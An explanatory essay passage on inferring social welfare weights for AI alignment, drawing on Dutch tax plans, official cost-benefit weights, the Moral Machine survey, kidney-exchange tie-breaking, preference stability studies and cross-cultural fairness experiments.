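The main Dutch political parties submit detailed tax plans to CPB, a non-partisan economic institute, before each national election. In *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017) calculated the weights implied by four parties' plans for the 2002 election. All four parties broadly favoured the poor over the rich, and the left-wing parties did so more strongly. But every party also gave people on middle incomes more weight than the working poor, and the implied weight for people with the highest incomes was slightly negative.

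A tax rate implies a negative weight on rich people's interests when it is so high that cutting it would raise revenue. The rich would gain from a cut, and the government would have more to spend on everyone else. A party that knows this and still keeps the rate acts as if making rich people worse off were good in itself.

The Socialist Party's plan withdrew a child subsidy completely at an income of €90,000, so the implied weights rise and then drop sharply around that point. Taken literally, these weights mean the party cared much more about families just below €90,000 than about families just above it. Presumably the party didn't believe this, and the method turned its choice of a round number for the cutoff into an apparent moral judgment.

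Jacobs and colleagues think politics explains most of the pattern. Middle-income voters are numerous, and parties that expect to govern in coalition have reason to stay close to the existing system. By the researchers' measure, the Labour and conservative-liberal plans changed the weights in current law by only 2 to 3 per cent, and even the Socialist plan changed them by only 14 per cent. The researchers call the results "political weights" to avoid suggesting that the parties were maximising welfare.

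Beliefs about incentives could explain the negative weights, which disappear if high earners respond less to tax than the researchers assumed, but not the preference for middle incomes, which appeared at every elasticity the researchers tried. Parties may also value things that the method leaves out. A party that thinks work gives people dignity may set low tax rates on low wages to encourage work, and researchers using the method would misread this as a lack of concern for the poor. Politicians may also make mistakes, such as confusing the tax rate on the last euro someone earns with the average rate on all of it.

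A different difficulty arises if voters think that people deserve more consideration the more tax they pay. *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2021) describes a worker who is equally well off under two tax systems. One taxes away all earnings, so the worker earns nothing and pays nothing. The other charges a fixed sum of ½ and leaves earnings untaxed. The worker would get a higher weight under the second system because they pay more tax there. The paper shows that no consistent ranking of tax policies can fit weights of this kind. The inverse-optimum method would still produce weights from the current tax schedule, but an AI could not build a shared objective from the view behind them.

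### Weights that officials write down

Some governments state their weights openly. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up what a policy is worth to everyone in money and counts each pound equally. The Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public projects, lets analysts count gains to poorer people more heavily. So did the 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the US government's guide to analysing regulations.

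Both derive the weights from the elasticity of marginal utility, usually written μ. This is the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when someone's income rises by 1 per cent. If μ is the same at every income, the value of an extra pound is proportional to 1/(income)^μ, which has the same form as Bargain's formula. Setting the weight at the median income to 1 gives

weight = (median income / income)^μ.

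Suppose the median income is £30,000, and a bus scheme would be worth £100 to a household with an income of £15,000 but would impose a £500 cost on a household with an income of £60,000.

| μ | Weight at £15,000 | Weight at £60,000 | Ratio | Weighted net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −£400 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 4.0 | −£50 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 6.1 | +£43 |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | 0.38 | 7.0 | +£74 |
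| 1.5 | 2.83 | 0.35 | 8.0 | +£106 |

Whether the scheme goes ahead depends on whether μ is 1.0 or 1.3, and the Treasury has used both. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting reports that the 2003 Green Book assumed 1.0, that Richard Layard and colleagues estimated 1.3 in 2008, and that Ben Groom and David Maddison reached 1.5 in 2018 by pooling several techniques. It adopts 1.0 for comparing people today with people in the future, who will probably be richer. For comparing rich and poor people alive now, the Green Book has used 1.3. The American revision used 1.4.

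Layard and colleagues based their estimate on surveys in which people rated their own happiness, so it comes closer than any tax schedule to measuring how much people benefit from money. One of Groom and Maddison's techniques infers μ from the British income tax by assuming that the tax imposes the same sacrifice of utility on everyone. To the extent that official weights rely on this technique, their agreement with tax policy would not independently confirm either.

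The formula also relies on Harsanyi's assumption of similarity, since it treats any two people with the same income as getting the same benefit from a pound. A person's weight does not depend on what they deserve or how much influence they have.

Taxes and official guidance can therefore imply very different weights within one country. At a μ of 1.4, a dollar for that average top-1-per-cent household would count for about 1 per cent as much as a dollar for the median family. Lockwood and Weinzierl inferred a weight more than fifty times as large from American taxes. An AI trying to learn the American rate would have to choose which part of the government to learn it from.

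### What happened to the official rates

The Treasury has been revising the Green Book, which is still in use. *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance* (Dunton, 2026) reported in February that a new edition was 40 per cent shorter and aimed to balance investment better between regions, after concerns that earlier guidance had favoured London and the South East. An independent review of the discount rate followed in June, and HM Treasury's *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* return to how to choose μ.

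The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the revised circular containing the American weights on 9 November 2023, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Agencies had to follow it for proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and for most final rules from 1 January 2025. In February 2025, a few weeks after a new president took office, OMB withdrew it and restored the 2003 version, which calls for a description of who gains and who loses but provides no weights.

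An AI that took its rate from the guidance in force in 2024 would have weighted a dollar for a household on half the median income about 2.6 times as heavily as a dollar for a household at the median. It would have weighted them equally if it had used the guidance in force a year later. The evidence about μ and Americans' sense of fairness probably didn't change that much in a year.

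## The Moral Machine and kidney allocation

Tax schedules and official guidance record what governments did, but voters may never have endorsed the weights behind them. In two projects, one on self-driving cars and the other on kidney transplants, researchers had members of the public choose repeatedly which of two people or groups to save. The researchers in each project estimated weights from the answers and put the weights into a program that could make such choices by itself.

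### Forty million choices about a crash

The Moral Machine is a website, opened in June 2016, that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five characters from a set of 20 that includes a girl, a male doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported on 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

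Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is random, and the other twelve include two each on gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. The website also randomises whether the car must swerve to save a group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The researchers could estimate the effect of each of these nine attributes while averaging over the rest.

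"The Moral Machine experiment" measured each preference by subtracting the probability of saving one kind of character from the probability of saving the other. For age the difference was 0.49, so respondents saved the younger characters about three times in four. The strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents had weaker preferences for saving women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. Of the respondents, 492,921 answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics divided them into groups with opposite preferences.

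Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their nine preferences were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Preferences for saving the young and high-status people were strongest in the Southern cluster and weakest in the Eastern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference than others for saving people over pets, and stronger preferences for saving women and fit people.

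*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) takes the following scores from the project's website.

| Preference for saving | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Younger people | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher-status people | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

On this scale, 0 marks the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 the strongest. Japan's 0.00 therefore doesn't mean that Japanese respondents ignored the number of people saved. A system that used the scores directly as weights would give saving one person and saving five the same value in Japan.

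Respondents in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may influence both those preferences and how much inequality a country tolerates. If the first explanation is right, the weight an AI learned for status would partly reflect how unequal the country already was.

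### From answers to a vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 Moral Machine answers from 1,303,778 people to build a system that could choose for a self-driving car. They meant it for emergencies that had no technical solution and that the law did not settle.

They describe each outcome by 23 numbers, most of which count how many characters of each type are in the group. Every voter has a weight for each number, and the weighted sum is that voter's score for the outcome. The probability that a voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

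Φ(score of x − score of z),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives 84 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 99.9 per cent. For each voter, the program looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable. It then averages all 1.3 million sets of weights into one set. In a crash, the car would score the available outcomes with the average weights and take the one with the highest score.

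Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, in the averaged model, this outcome wins or ties for first under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar rules qualify, including the Borda count. The choice of voting rule seems unimportant here only because the averaging has already replaced a varied population with a single noisy voter. The next table shows what averaging can lose, using three voters who consider whether the car should save one child or two adults.

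| Voter | Child's lead in score | Chance of choosing the child |
|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 16% |
| Second | −1 | 16% |
| Third | +3 | 99.9% |
| Average | +0.33 | 44% |

A vote would probably save the adults, but averaging the voters' weights saves the child, because the third voter answers so predictably that their weights count for more than the other two voters' combined. Averaging therefore uses consistency as the unit for comparing different people's preferences, as do the reward models behind chatbots.

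Such reversals seem to be rare in the real data. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the average weights and a Borda count over the individual voters' models agreed 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options, and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. But the test doesn't check whether the individual models are accurate, and each is based on only about 14 answers. In the researchers' simulations, which had ten features, 30 answers per voter led to the right winner only 84.3 per cent of the time. With 14 answers and 23 weights, some set of weights will usually match every answer a voter gave, and doubling those weights will improve the fit further, so the answers alone don't limit that voter's influence. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the noise to cancel out across voters, and pointed to later work that shares information between them.

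### What the survey could not record

The Moral Machine's participants were self-selected. Awad and colleagues concede that the sample may not match any country's population, and warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies want. They are somewhat reassured that the country clusters resemble ones earlier researchers found by other means.

Sample sizes also vary widely across the 130 countries, from 101 to 448,125 respondents. An average over respondents would mostly reflect the countries where the website was popular. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) instead fits one set of 24 weights to each country's answers and treats each country as one voter. This keeps the large samples from dominating, but it can give a hundred volunteers in one country as much influence as several hundred thousand in another.

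The format would still be a problem with more volunteers, because someone who thinks the car should ignore age cannot say so. They can only try to disregard age when choosing, which moves the average difference closer to zero without changing its direction. A difference of 0.49 could mean that nearly everybody leans towards saving the young, or that about half of the respondents always save the young and the rest ignore age. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) reports several studies with a revised format and concludes that the forced choices had produced the apparent wish to treat lives unequally. If Bigman and Gray are right, the weights on age, gender and status partly reflect choices that many people would have preferred not to make.

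Researchers have nevertheless come to use the survey as a standard. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad described its original purpose as purely descriptive. The paper criticises moving from describing people's preferences to automating decisions, and using moral dilemmas to test whether a machine behaves ethically. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) is a more recent example of such testing. It put up to 10,000 crash scenarios to each language model and measured how far the model's nine preferences were from the worldwide averages of 2018. A model that matched those averages exactly would reflect a blend of the three clusters, which might not be what people in any one cluster want.

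### Eight kidney patients

Many people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. Kidney exchanges let these pairs trade donors. An algorithm decides who trades with whom, and often several sets of trades would achieve the largest possible number of transplants. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used public judgments to break these ties.

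The researchers first asked 100 people online to name four characteristics that a kidney allocation policy morally ought to consider, and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider, though the instructions had used it as an example. Health-related behaviour came up 53 times and general health 44 times. Having dependents came fourth with only 18 mentions, so the researchers kept just the top three.

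They then gave each characteristic two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. These values make eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs, choosing which patient in each should get a single kidney.

From these 8,092 choices, the researchers estimated a score p for each profile with the Bradley–Terry model, here in the form

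probability of choosing i over j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Only the ratios between scores matter, so they set the highest score to 1.

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | In remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | No | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | In remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | In remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | No | 0.011 |
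| 70 | Frequent | In remission | 0.003 |

The top two scores imply that people choose the first patient over the second 81 per cent of the time. As Freedman and colleagues point out, they don't imply that saving the first is four times as important. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this kind of misreading the main weakness of the approach. If everyone thought the first patient had a very slightly better claim, they might all choose that patient every time, and the ratio between the scores would be infinite.

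Freedman and colleagues limited the effect of the scores by running the algorithm twice. The first run counts every patient equally and finds the maximum number of transplants. The second run picks the set of trades with the highest total score among those that achieve at least that number. Suppose one pair could trade with either of two others, but not both. The scores decide which of the two gets the kidney, but they cannot reduce the number of people who get one. If the algorithm had used the scores as ordinary weights, one patient with the top profile would have outweighed seven patients, one from each of the other profiles. The researchers ruled this out because their survey had not asked people to compare different numbers of patients.

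They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. Both the standard algorithm and the new one matched about 61.7 per cent of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched every profile at about the same rate, but the new one matched patients with the highest score nearly twice as often as patients with the lowest. Almost all the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs were easy enough to match that their scores made little difference.

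In a further test, Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on down to 0.993, which kept the order of the profiles but made the gaps between them tiny. The matches hardly changed. The algorithm was using the survey as a ranking, so whether the public valued one profile twice or ten times as much as another had practically no effect on who got a kidney.

The work was a proof of concept, and the researchers advised against using their scores in a real exchange without consulting doctors, patients and donors. A separate problem is who is entitled to provide such judgments.

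### Kinds of people and individual people

Neither project learned a rate between two particular people's utilities, which is what an assistant would need for Mira and Tom. These systems assign weights to characteristics such as youth, status or heavy drinking, so everyone with the same characteristics gets the same weight. If Mira and Tom both needed a kidney and were both 30-year-old light drinkers in otherwise good health, they would get the same score, even if dialysis made Mira miserable and Tom barely minded it. This is because the profiles don't include how much a patient wants the kidney or would benefit from it.

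Noothigattu and colleagues' system does have a rate between individuals, but it applies to the voters. It determines how much one voter's opinion about a crash counts relative to another's, and doesn't measure how much either person in front of the car has to lose.

The weights given to different kinds of people may still partly reflect beliefs about how much they would benefit. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Some wanted to know about a patient's drinking because it might predict how well the new kidney would do. Others thought patients who had ignored warnings should bear some responsibility. Time spent waiting mattered to some as a sign of urgency, to others as a measure of suffering so far, and to others because they thought it fair to respect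 the queue.

A program that fits a single weight to drinking combines the prediction with the blame. This may not matter much for kidney allocation, since both count against the drinker. But an AI that applied the same weight to housing or food aid would penalise people for a medical risk or a fault that isn't relevant to those decisions.

### Asking the same person again

Both projects surveyed people once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people to compare kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared in every session with the order of the patients and their characteristics shuffled. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

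When nearly everyone agreed about a case, individuals almost never changed their minds. In controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study answered each of the six repeated cases the same way every time. Even the lower rates matter for a survey that asks each question once. Someone who departs from their usual answer 14 per cent of the time has about a 24 per cent chance of contradicting themselves if asked twice.

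Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the reversals. In the controversial cases of the second study, people took longer to give their unusual answers than their usual ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case). Reversals were also more common when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. This is fairly reassuring for an AI, because many of the reversals concern choices that the person finds close.

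The fitted weights vary too. Boerstler and colleagues built a separate linear model from each session in the second study. On average, two models of the same person agreed on 82.7 per cent of all possible pairs of patients. Models of two different people agreed 77.7 per cent of the time, though those models used data from all sessions rather than one. The researchers also simulated people who followed fixed rules without error, and models of the same simulated person agreed only 89.3 per cent of the time. This suggests that much of the apparent change in a real person's weights comes from fitting a model to 60 answers.

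Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with eight characteristics per patient. Of 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Their answers to repeated cases changed 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case, and changed more often when each patient had some advantages over the other. Since most participants dropped out or failed attention checks, the general public may be less consistent than these 404.

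Personal models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the most unstable participants than for the most stable ones. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse over time. Some other participants gradually relied more on whichever characteristic they considered most important. They may have been working out what they really thought, or getting tired. An AI should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but it couldn't tell the two cases apart from the choices alone.

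### Thresholds, tallies and turns

A weight counts each extra unit of something equally. Half of the people in the interview study did not reason like this. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. An ordinary weight fitted to such a person's answers will make the difference between one dependent and three count twice as much as the difference between none and one, when the person sees no difference between one and three. Other interviewees ignored small differences, or counted how many characteristics favoured each patient. Six of the 20 expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and four changed their opinions during the interview.

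*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-stage model. The first stage learns how a person edits each characteristic, for instance by ignoring it, applying a threshold or giving less credit for each extra unit. The second stage uses a fixed rule to combine the edited values. On kidney decisions, these models predicted people's choices at least as well as earlier models and showed which rules of thumb a person seemed to be using.

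Linear weights may still be a useful first approximation. One method in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) gives a language model the weights fitted to a person's earlier choices and instructs it to rely on them unless the person's explanations reveal a threshold or a strict priority.

Some moral views can't be modeled one case at a time. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider someone who wants an automated rule to avoid harming protected groups disproportionately. Whom this person would save in one crash depends on whom the rule saves in all the others, which a survey about single crashes leaves out. Flanigan and Si prove that, for views of this kind in which judgments about different cases depend most strongly on one another, no number of separate comparisons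 can reveal that the person holds them.

Taking turns has the same structure. Suppose Mira's neighbours take a survey on whether she or Tom should clean on Saturday. Those who believe in a rota need to know who cleaned last week. If they have to answer without knowing, they may pick at random, and a program will treat them as having no firm view.

Flanigan and Si also describe people whose priorities conflict, such as someone who must choose between their mother and 1,000 strangers. Forcing them to answer hides the conflict. In simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions a program needed to learn their preferences. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people about their priorities before presenting any cases, so that people could tell a program about the rota before answering its question about Saturday.

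## Fairness judgments in sixty countries

The Moral Machine sorted countries into clusters, but its participants were volunteers and their answers had no consequences. To learn whether cultures compare people's interests differently, researchers need ordinary members of each society to make the same decision with real stakes. Anthropologists and economists began collecting such evidence in the 1990s, at first in very small societies.

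### Games in fifteen small societies

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran economic games in 15 societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the other player can't refuse. Someone who cared only about money, and expected others to do the same, would offer almost nothing in either game.

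Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) summarises the 2001 conclusions of Henrich's team, who found that people in all 15 societies were much less selfish than the player in economics textbooks. They also found that a society's involvement in markets and its payoff to cooperation predicted how its members played, but players' individual characteristics did not.

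Some results had little to do with comparing interests. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players refused offers of more than half. Henrich's team linked this to local customs under which accepting a large gift creates a debt.

A second round of fieldwork, published in 2010, again found fairer offers in societies that bought more of their food. It also found fairer offers among followers of world religions such as Islam and Christianity, though not on every measure. These links became harder to interpret in 2011, when Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace pointed out that the earlier studies had mostly sampled one community per society. In 16 villages of a single Indian people, the Pahari Korwa, they found about as much variation in cooperation as others had found between cultures, and attributed the variation to demography and ecology. An AI that learned "the Machiguenga rate" from the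 earlier studies might therefore have learned only the rate of one village.

These games also mix fairness with other motives. A player who offers 40 per cent may consider that fair or may only fear a refusal. Dictators can't be refused, but they still have to weigh fairness against keeping the money. Spectators can't be refused either, and they have no money of their own at stake.

### Six dollars for one of two workers

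*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports a spectator experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, which contain about 80 per cent of the world's population. *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026. Draft slides of the same title (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) describe the design. The polling company Gallup recruited representative samples in 2018, with at least 1,000 people per country and more than 3,600 in China.

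Each spectator made one decision about two real workers, whom the researchers had hired through an online marketplace. One worker had earned a six-dollar bonus and the other had earned none. The spectator could leave the bonuses unchanged, reduce the gap or equalise them, and the workers received whatever the spectator chose. The researchers randomly assigned each spectator to one of three conditions.

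| Condition | Why one worker got the bonus | Leave alone | Reduce the gap | Equalise | Average inequality accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Lottery | 6 and 0 | 4.50 and 1.50 | 3 and 3 | 0.366 |
| Merit | Higher productivity | 6 and 0 | 4.50 and 1.50 | 3 and 3 | 0.678 |
| Cost | Lottery | 6 and 0 | 3.60 and 1.20 | 2 and 2 | 0.417 |

The averages in the last column come from Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*. If the workers end up with x and y, the inequality is

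|x − y| / (x + y).

This measure is 1 if the spectator leaves the bonus alone, 0.5 if they choose the middle option and 0 if they choose equal pay. With two people, it works as a Gini coefficient.

People accepted 85 per cent more inequality when the bonus was based on merit instead of luck. They accepted only 14 per cent more when half of any money redistributed from the winner was lost. In the 2022 review, Almås and colleagues report that this loss led people to accept more inequality in only about a third of the countries.

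### Three views of a fair division

The researchers distinguish three views. An egalitarian considers the gap unfair whether it came from luck or performance. A meritocrat accepts a gap that came from performance but not one that came from luck. A libertarian, in their sense of the word, accepts both.

Each spectator saw only one condition, so the researchers can't tell which view a particular person holds, but they can estimate the share of people who hold each view by comparing groups. Suppose 80 per cent of a country's spectators accept some inequality in the merit condition and 30 per cent do in the luck condition. The estimate is then 20 per cent egalitarians, 30 per cent libertarians and 50 per cent meritocrats, the last being the difference between the two conditions. This assumes that nobody accepts lottery winnings but objects to rewarding performance.

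*The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar, 2026) reports that the published study classifies 37 per cent of people worldwide as meritocrats, 37 per cent as libertarians and 27 per cent as egalitarians (figures are rounded). Il Sole 24 Ore puts libertarians at just under 20 per cent, which is too few to produce an average of 0.366 in the luck condition. The meritocratic share was highest in Canada, at 70 per cent, followed by Australia at 68 and Italy at 65. The libertarian share was highest in China, at 71 per cent, followed by Vietnam at 64 and Uganda at 63. Egalitarian shares varied less.

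Norwegian spectators accepted the least inequality due to luck and Chinese spectators the most. Countries rank differently when the bonus depends on merit. In the 2020 draft, Canada had the second-lowest acceptance of inequality due to luck but was among the 20 countries most accepting of inequality due to merit. India had the third-highest acceptance of inequality due to luck but accepted less inequality due to merit than Canada did.

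Richer countries have a larger share of meritocrats (its correlation with the logarithm of national income per person is 0.62). Almås and colleagues don't know why. People who live under meritocratic institutions may come to see them as fair, or people with meritocratic views may vote for such institutions. In the draft, spectators from more unequal societies also left more inequality in place. An AI that learned from these judgments could be learning what people have got used to.

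### Disagreement inside each country

About three in ten Canadians aren't meritocrats, and about three in ten people in China aren't libertarians, so an AI that guesses someone's view from their nationality has a good chance of being wrong. Other personal details hardly help. In the 2020 draft, women accepted 0.013 less inequality than men on the scale from 0 to 1, and people in cities accepted 0.011 less than people elsewhere. Both differences are small compared with the effect of merit in the same analysis, which was 0.259.

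The three views also simplify what people think. In *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) found that most respondents held intermediate positions rather than strictly egalitarian or libertarian ones.

Some of the variation seems to come from upbringing. Almås and colleagues report that most Norwegian fifth-graders are egalitarians, while most children from the seventh grade onwards are meritocrats. In an American trial, researchers assigned three- and four-year-olds at random to pre-school, a parenting programme or neither. More than two years later, those who had gone to pre-school were more egalitarian than those who had received neither.

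The contrast between Norway and China extends to how adults treat young children. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, the economist Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, describes a follow-up experiment in which adults could redistribute rewards between children. Adults in China accepted almost as much inequality due to luck among five-year-olds as among adults, while Norwegians accepted practically none. *Fair or Unfair?*, from the Norwegian School of Economics, reports that adults in Shanghai believed more strongly than Norwegians that children should learn that life is not always fair. The more strongly people believed this, the more inequality they allowed. Some of them may have left a child with nothing as a lesson, without thinking that the other child's interests counted for more.

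People who agree about fairness can still disagree about policy because they have different beliefs about whether the rich got their money through work or luck. The experiment avoids this problem by telling spectators why one worker got the bonus. An AI that learned from opinions about real salaries would have to separate people's views on fairness from their beliefs about how the rich got rich.

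### Accepting a gap or declining to interfere

A spectator who dislikes interfering will leave the bonus alone, and the researchers will count that as accepting the gap. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, suspected that this explained much of the Chinese result. They ran a similar experiment with students at elite universities in China and France, but started some spectators with a split of 12 and 0 and others with 7 and 5. Someone who likes large gaps has a reason to keep the first split but not the second.

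Chinese students kept the initial split more often than French students in both cases. The Chinese students who did change it distinguished clearly between merit and luck. When the split began at 12 and 0, they also gave the loser about as much as the French did. Belguise and colleagues attribute the reluctance to change the split to a weak sense of political agency. This reluctance was strongest among students from working-class and farming families, and absent among those whose families had closer ties to the private sector.

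Excluding everyone who kept the initial split also excludes any real libertarians, who would keep a split of 7 and 5 as readily as one of 12 and 0. We therefore can't conclude from the merit–luck gap among the remaining students that libertarian views are rare in China. Belguise and colleagues have some separate evidence that Chinese students responded as much as French students to unequal opportunities between workers. Students at elite universities may differ from the general public, but a survey described in Urban (2025), *Inequality acceptance in China*, found that people in China also called hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck, much like Americans.

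The explanation matters a great deal to an AI that divides things nobody has yet received. If Chinese spectators really think a lottery winner should keep everything, the AI should perhaps respect lotteries. But if they only dislike interfering, their choices give it little guidance on how to divide them.

Tungodden suggests another possibility, that "luck" doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. In some cultures, people believe everything happens for a reason, so a spectator there may think the winner of a draw was meant to win. Two spectators could then apply the same idea of fairness to what they see as different facts.

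### A different rate or a different rule?

The experiment recorded people's choices but not their reasoning, so it can't show directly whether people everywhere use Binmore's procedure and differ only in their social indices. But we can check whether the choices fit his proportional rule.

If both workers start with nothing, equal indices lead to 3 and 3, and indices of 3 to 1 lead to 4.50 and 1.50. No finite ratio leads to 6 and 0. But if the spectator takes the status quo to be the situation after the lottery, one worker already has the six dollars. No option would then make both workers better off, so the rule leaves the money where it is, whatever the indices. A Norwegian and a Chinese spectator could therefore share both the rule and the indices, and disagree only about whether the bargain starts before or after the lottery.

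The cost condition gives some support to Binmore. Under the proportional rule with equal indices and a status quo of nothing, the spectator should equalise the bonuses even if this wastes two dollars. A utilitarian should care about the waste. For example, if utility is the square root of money, a utilitarian who weights the workers equally chooses $3 and $3 when redistribution is free, but $3.60 and $1.20 when it is costly. Accepted inequality would then rise from 0 to 0.5, but in the experiment the average rose by 0.05.

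We would expect this if many spectators used the proportional rule, but also if they simply liked equal shares. A utilitarian who assumes that utility levels off very sharply would also choose 2 and 2.

The comparison between luck and merit is harder for Binmore to explain. If each culture had one fixed rate at which it favoured winners, the cultures that accepted more inequality due to luck should also accept more due to merit. Almås and colleagues instead found that people outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accepted more inequality due to luck than people in member countries did, but less due to merit.

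Binmore could reply that indices depend on context as well as culture. So far the data are consistent with his view that indices respond in the same direction everywhere, though the response to merit was very small in China and India, where more than a third of the world's people live. But if every culture can have a separate index for every context, the theory will fit almost any set of answers and won't help an AI in a context it hasn't seen.

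For an AI, the disagreement over luck is better described as a difference in rules. Canadian and Chinese spectators mostly differ over whether winning a lottery is a reason for one person to have more. An AI that learned only how much inequality each country accepted on average would miss this and treat lottery winnings and wages alike.

### Why accepted gaps are not yet rates

The averages do not show what rates spectators favoured, because different sets of choices can produce the same average. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone chose 4.50 and 1.50, a rate of 3 to 1. It could also mean that half the spectators left the bonus alone and the other half equalised it, in which case nobody favoured 3 to 1. Inequalities of 0.366 and 0.678 correspond to splits of about 2.2 to 1 and 5.2 to 1, neither of which a spectator could choose.

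Even a spectator who chooses 4.50 and 1.50 has divided money, not utility. As with the earlier 40–60 split, the implied weight depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a worker gets more, and on what else the workers have. If utility is the logarithm of money and the workers have nothing else, the choice implies a weight of 3 on the winner. If each already has $100, it implies a weight of about 1.03, because a few dollars hardly change what the next one is worth. The spectators didn't know how much the workers had.

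They also did not know which worker wanted the money more. This strengthens the experiment because the difference between the luck and merit conditions probably reflects desert much more than wants. But it makes the results less useful to a household assistant, which has to compare people whose wants differ. And if people in different cultures learn different utility scales, as in Schulz's simulation, people in two countries could accept the same gap in dollars and still disagree about the gap in utility.

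### One pair of people, two cultures

Now suppose an AI knows two cultures' rates exactly, despite all these difficulties. It manages a fund of 100 for Adam and Eve, who have both lost their homes in a flood. Donors from the first culture weight Adam's and Eve's utility 1 to 1, while donors from the second weight them 3 to 1 because Adam is an elder. Both cultures measure each person's utility as the square root of the money that person receives, and both want to maximize the weighted sum.

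At a rate of r to 1, the best split gives Adam r² times as much money as Eve. The best split is therefore 50 each at the first culture's rate, and 90 for Adam and 10 for Eve at the second's. The next table shows some ways to compromise.

| Method | Adam's weight for each 1 of Eve's | Adam gets | Eve gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Adam's weights (1 and 3) | 2.00 | 80 | 20 |
| Average Eve's weights (1 and 1/3) | 1.50 | 69 | 31 |
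| Multiply the rates and take the square root | 1.73 | 75 | 25 |
| Each culture divides half the fund | 1.53 | 70 | 30 |
| Nash bargain, with nothing paid if talks fail | 1.62 | 72 | 28 |

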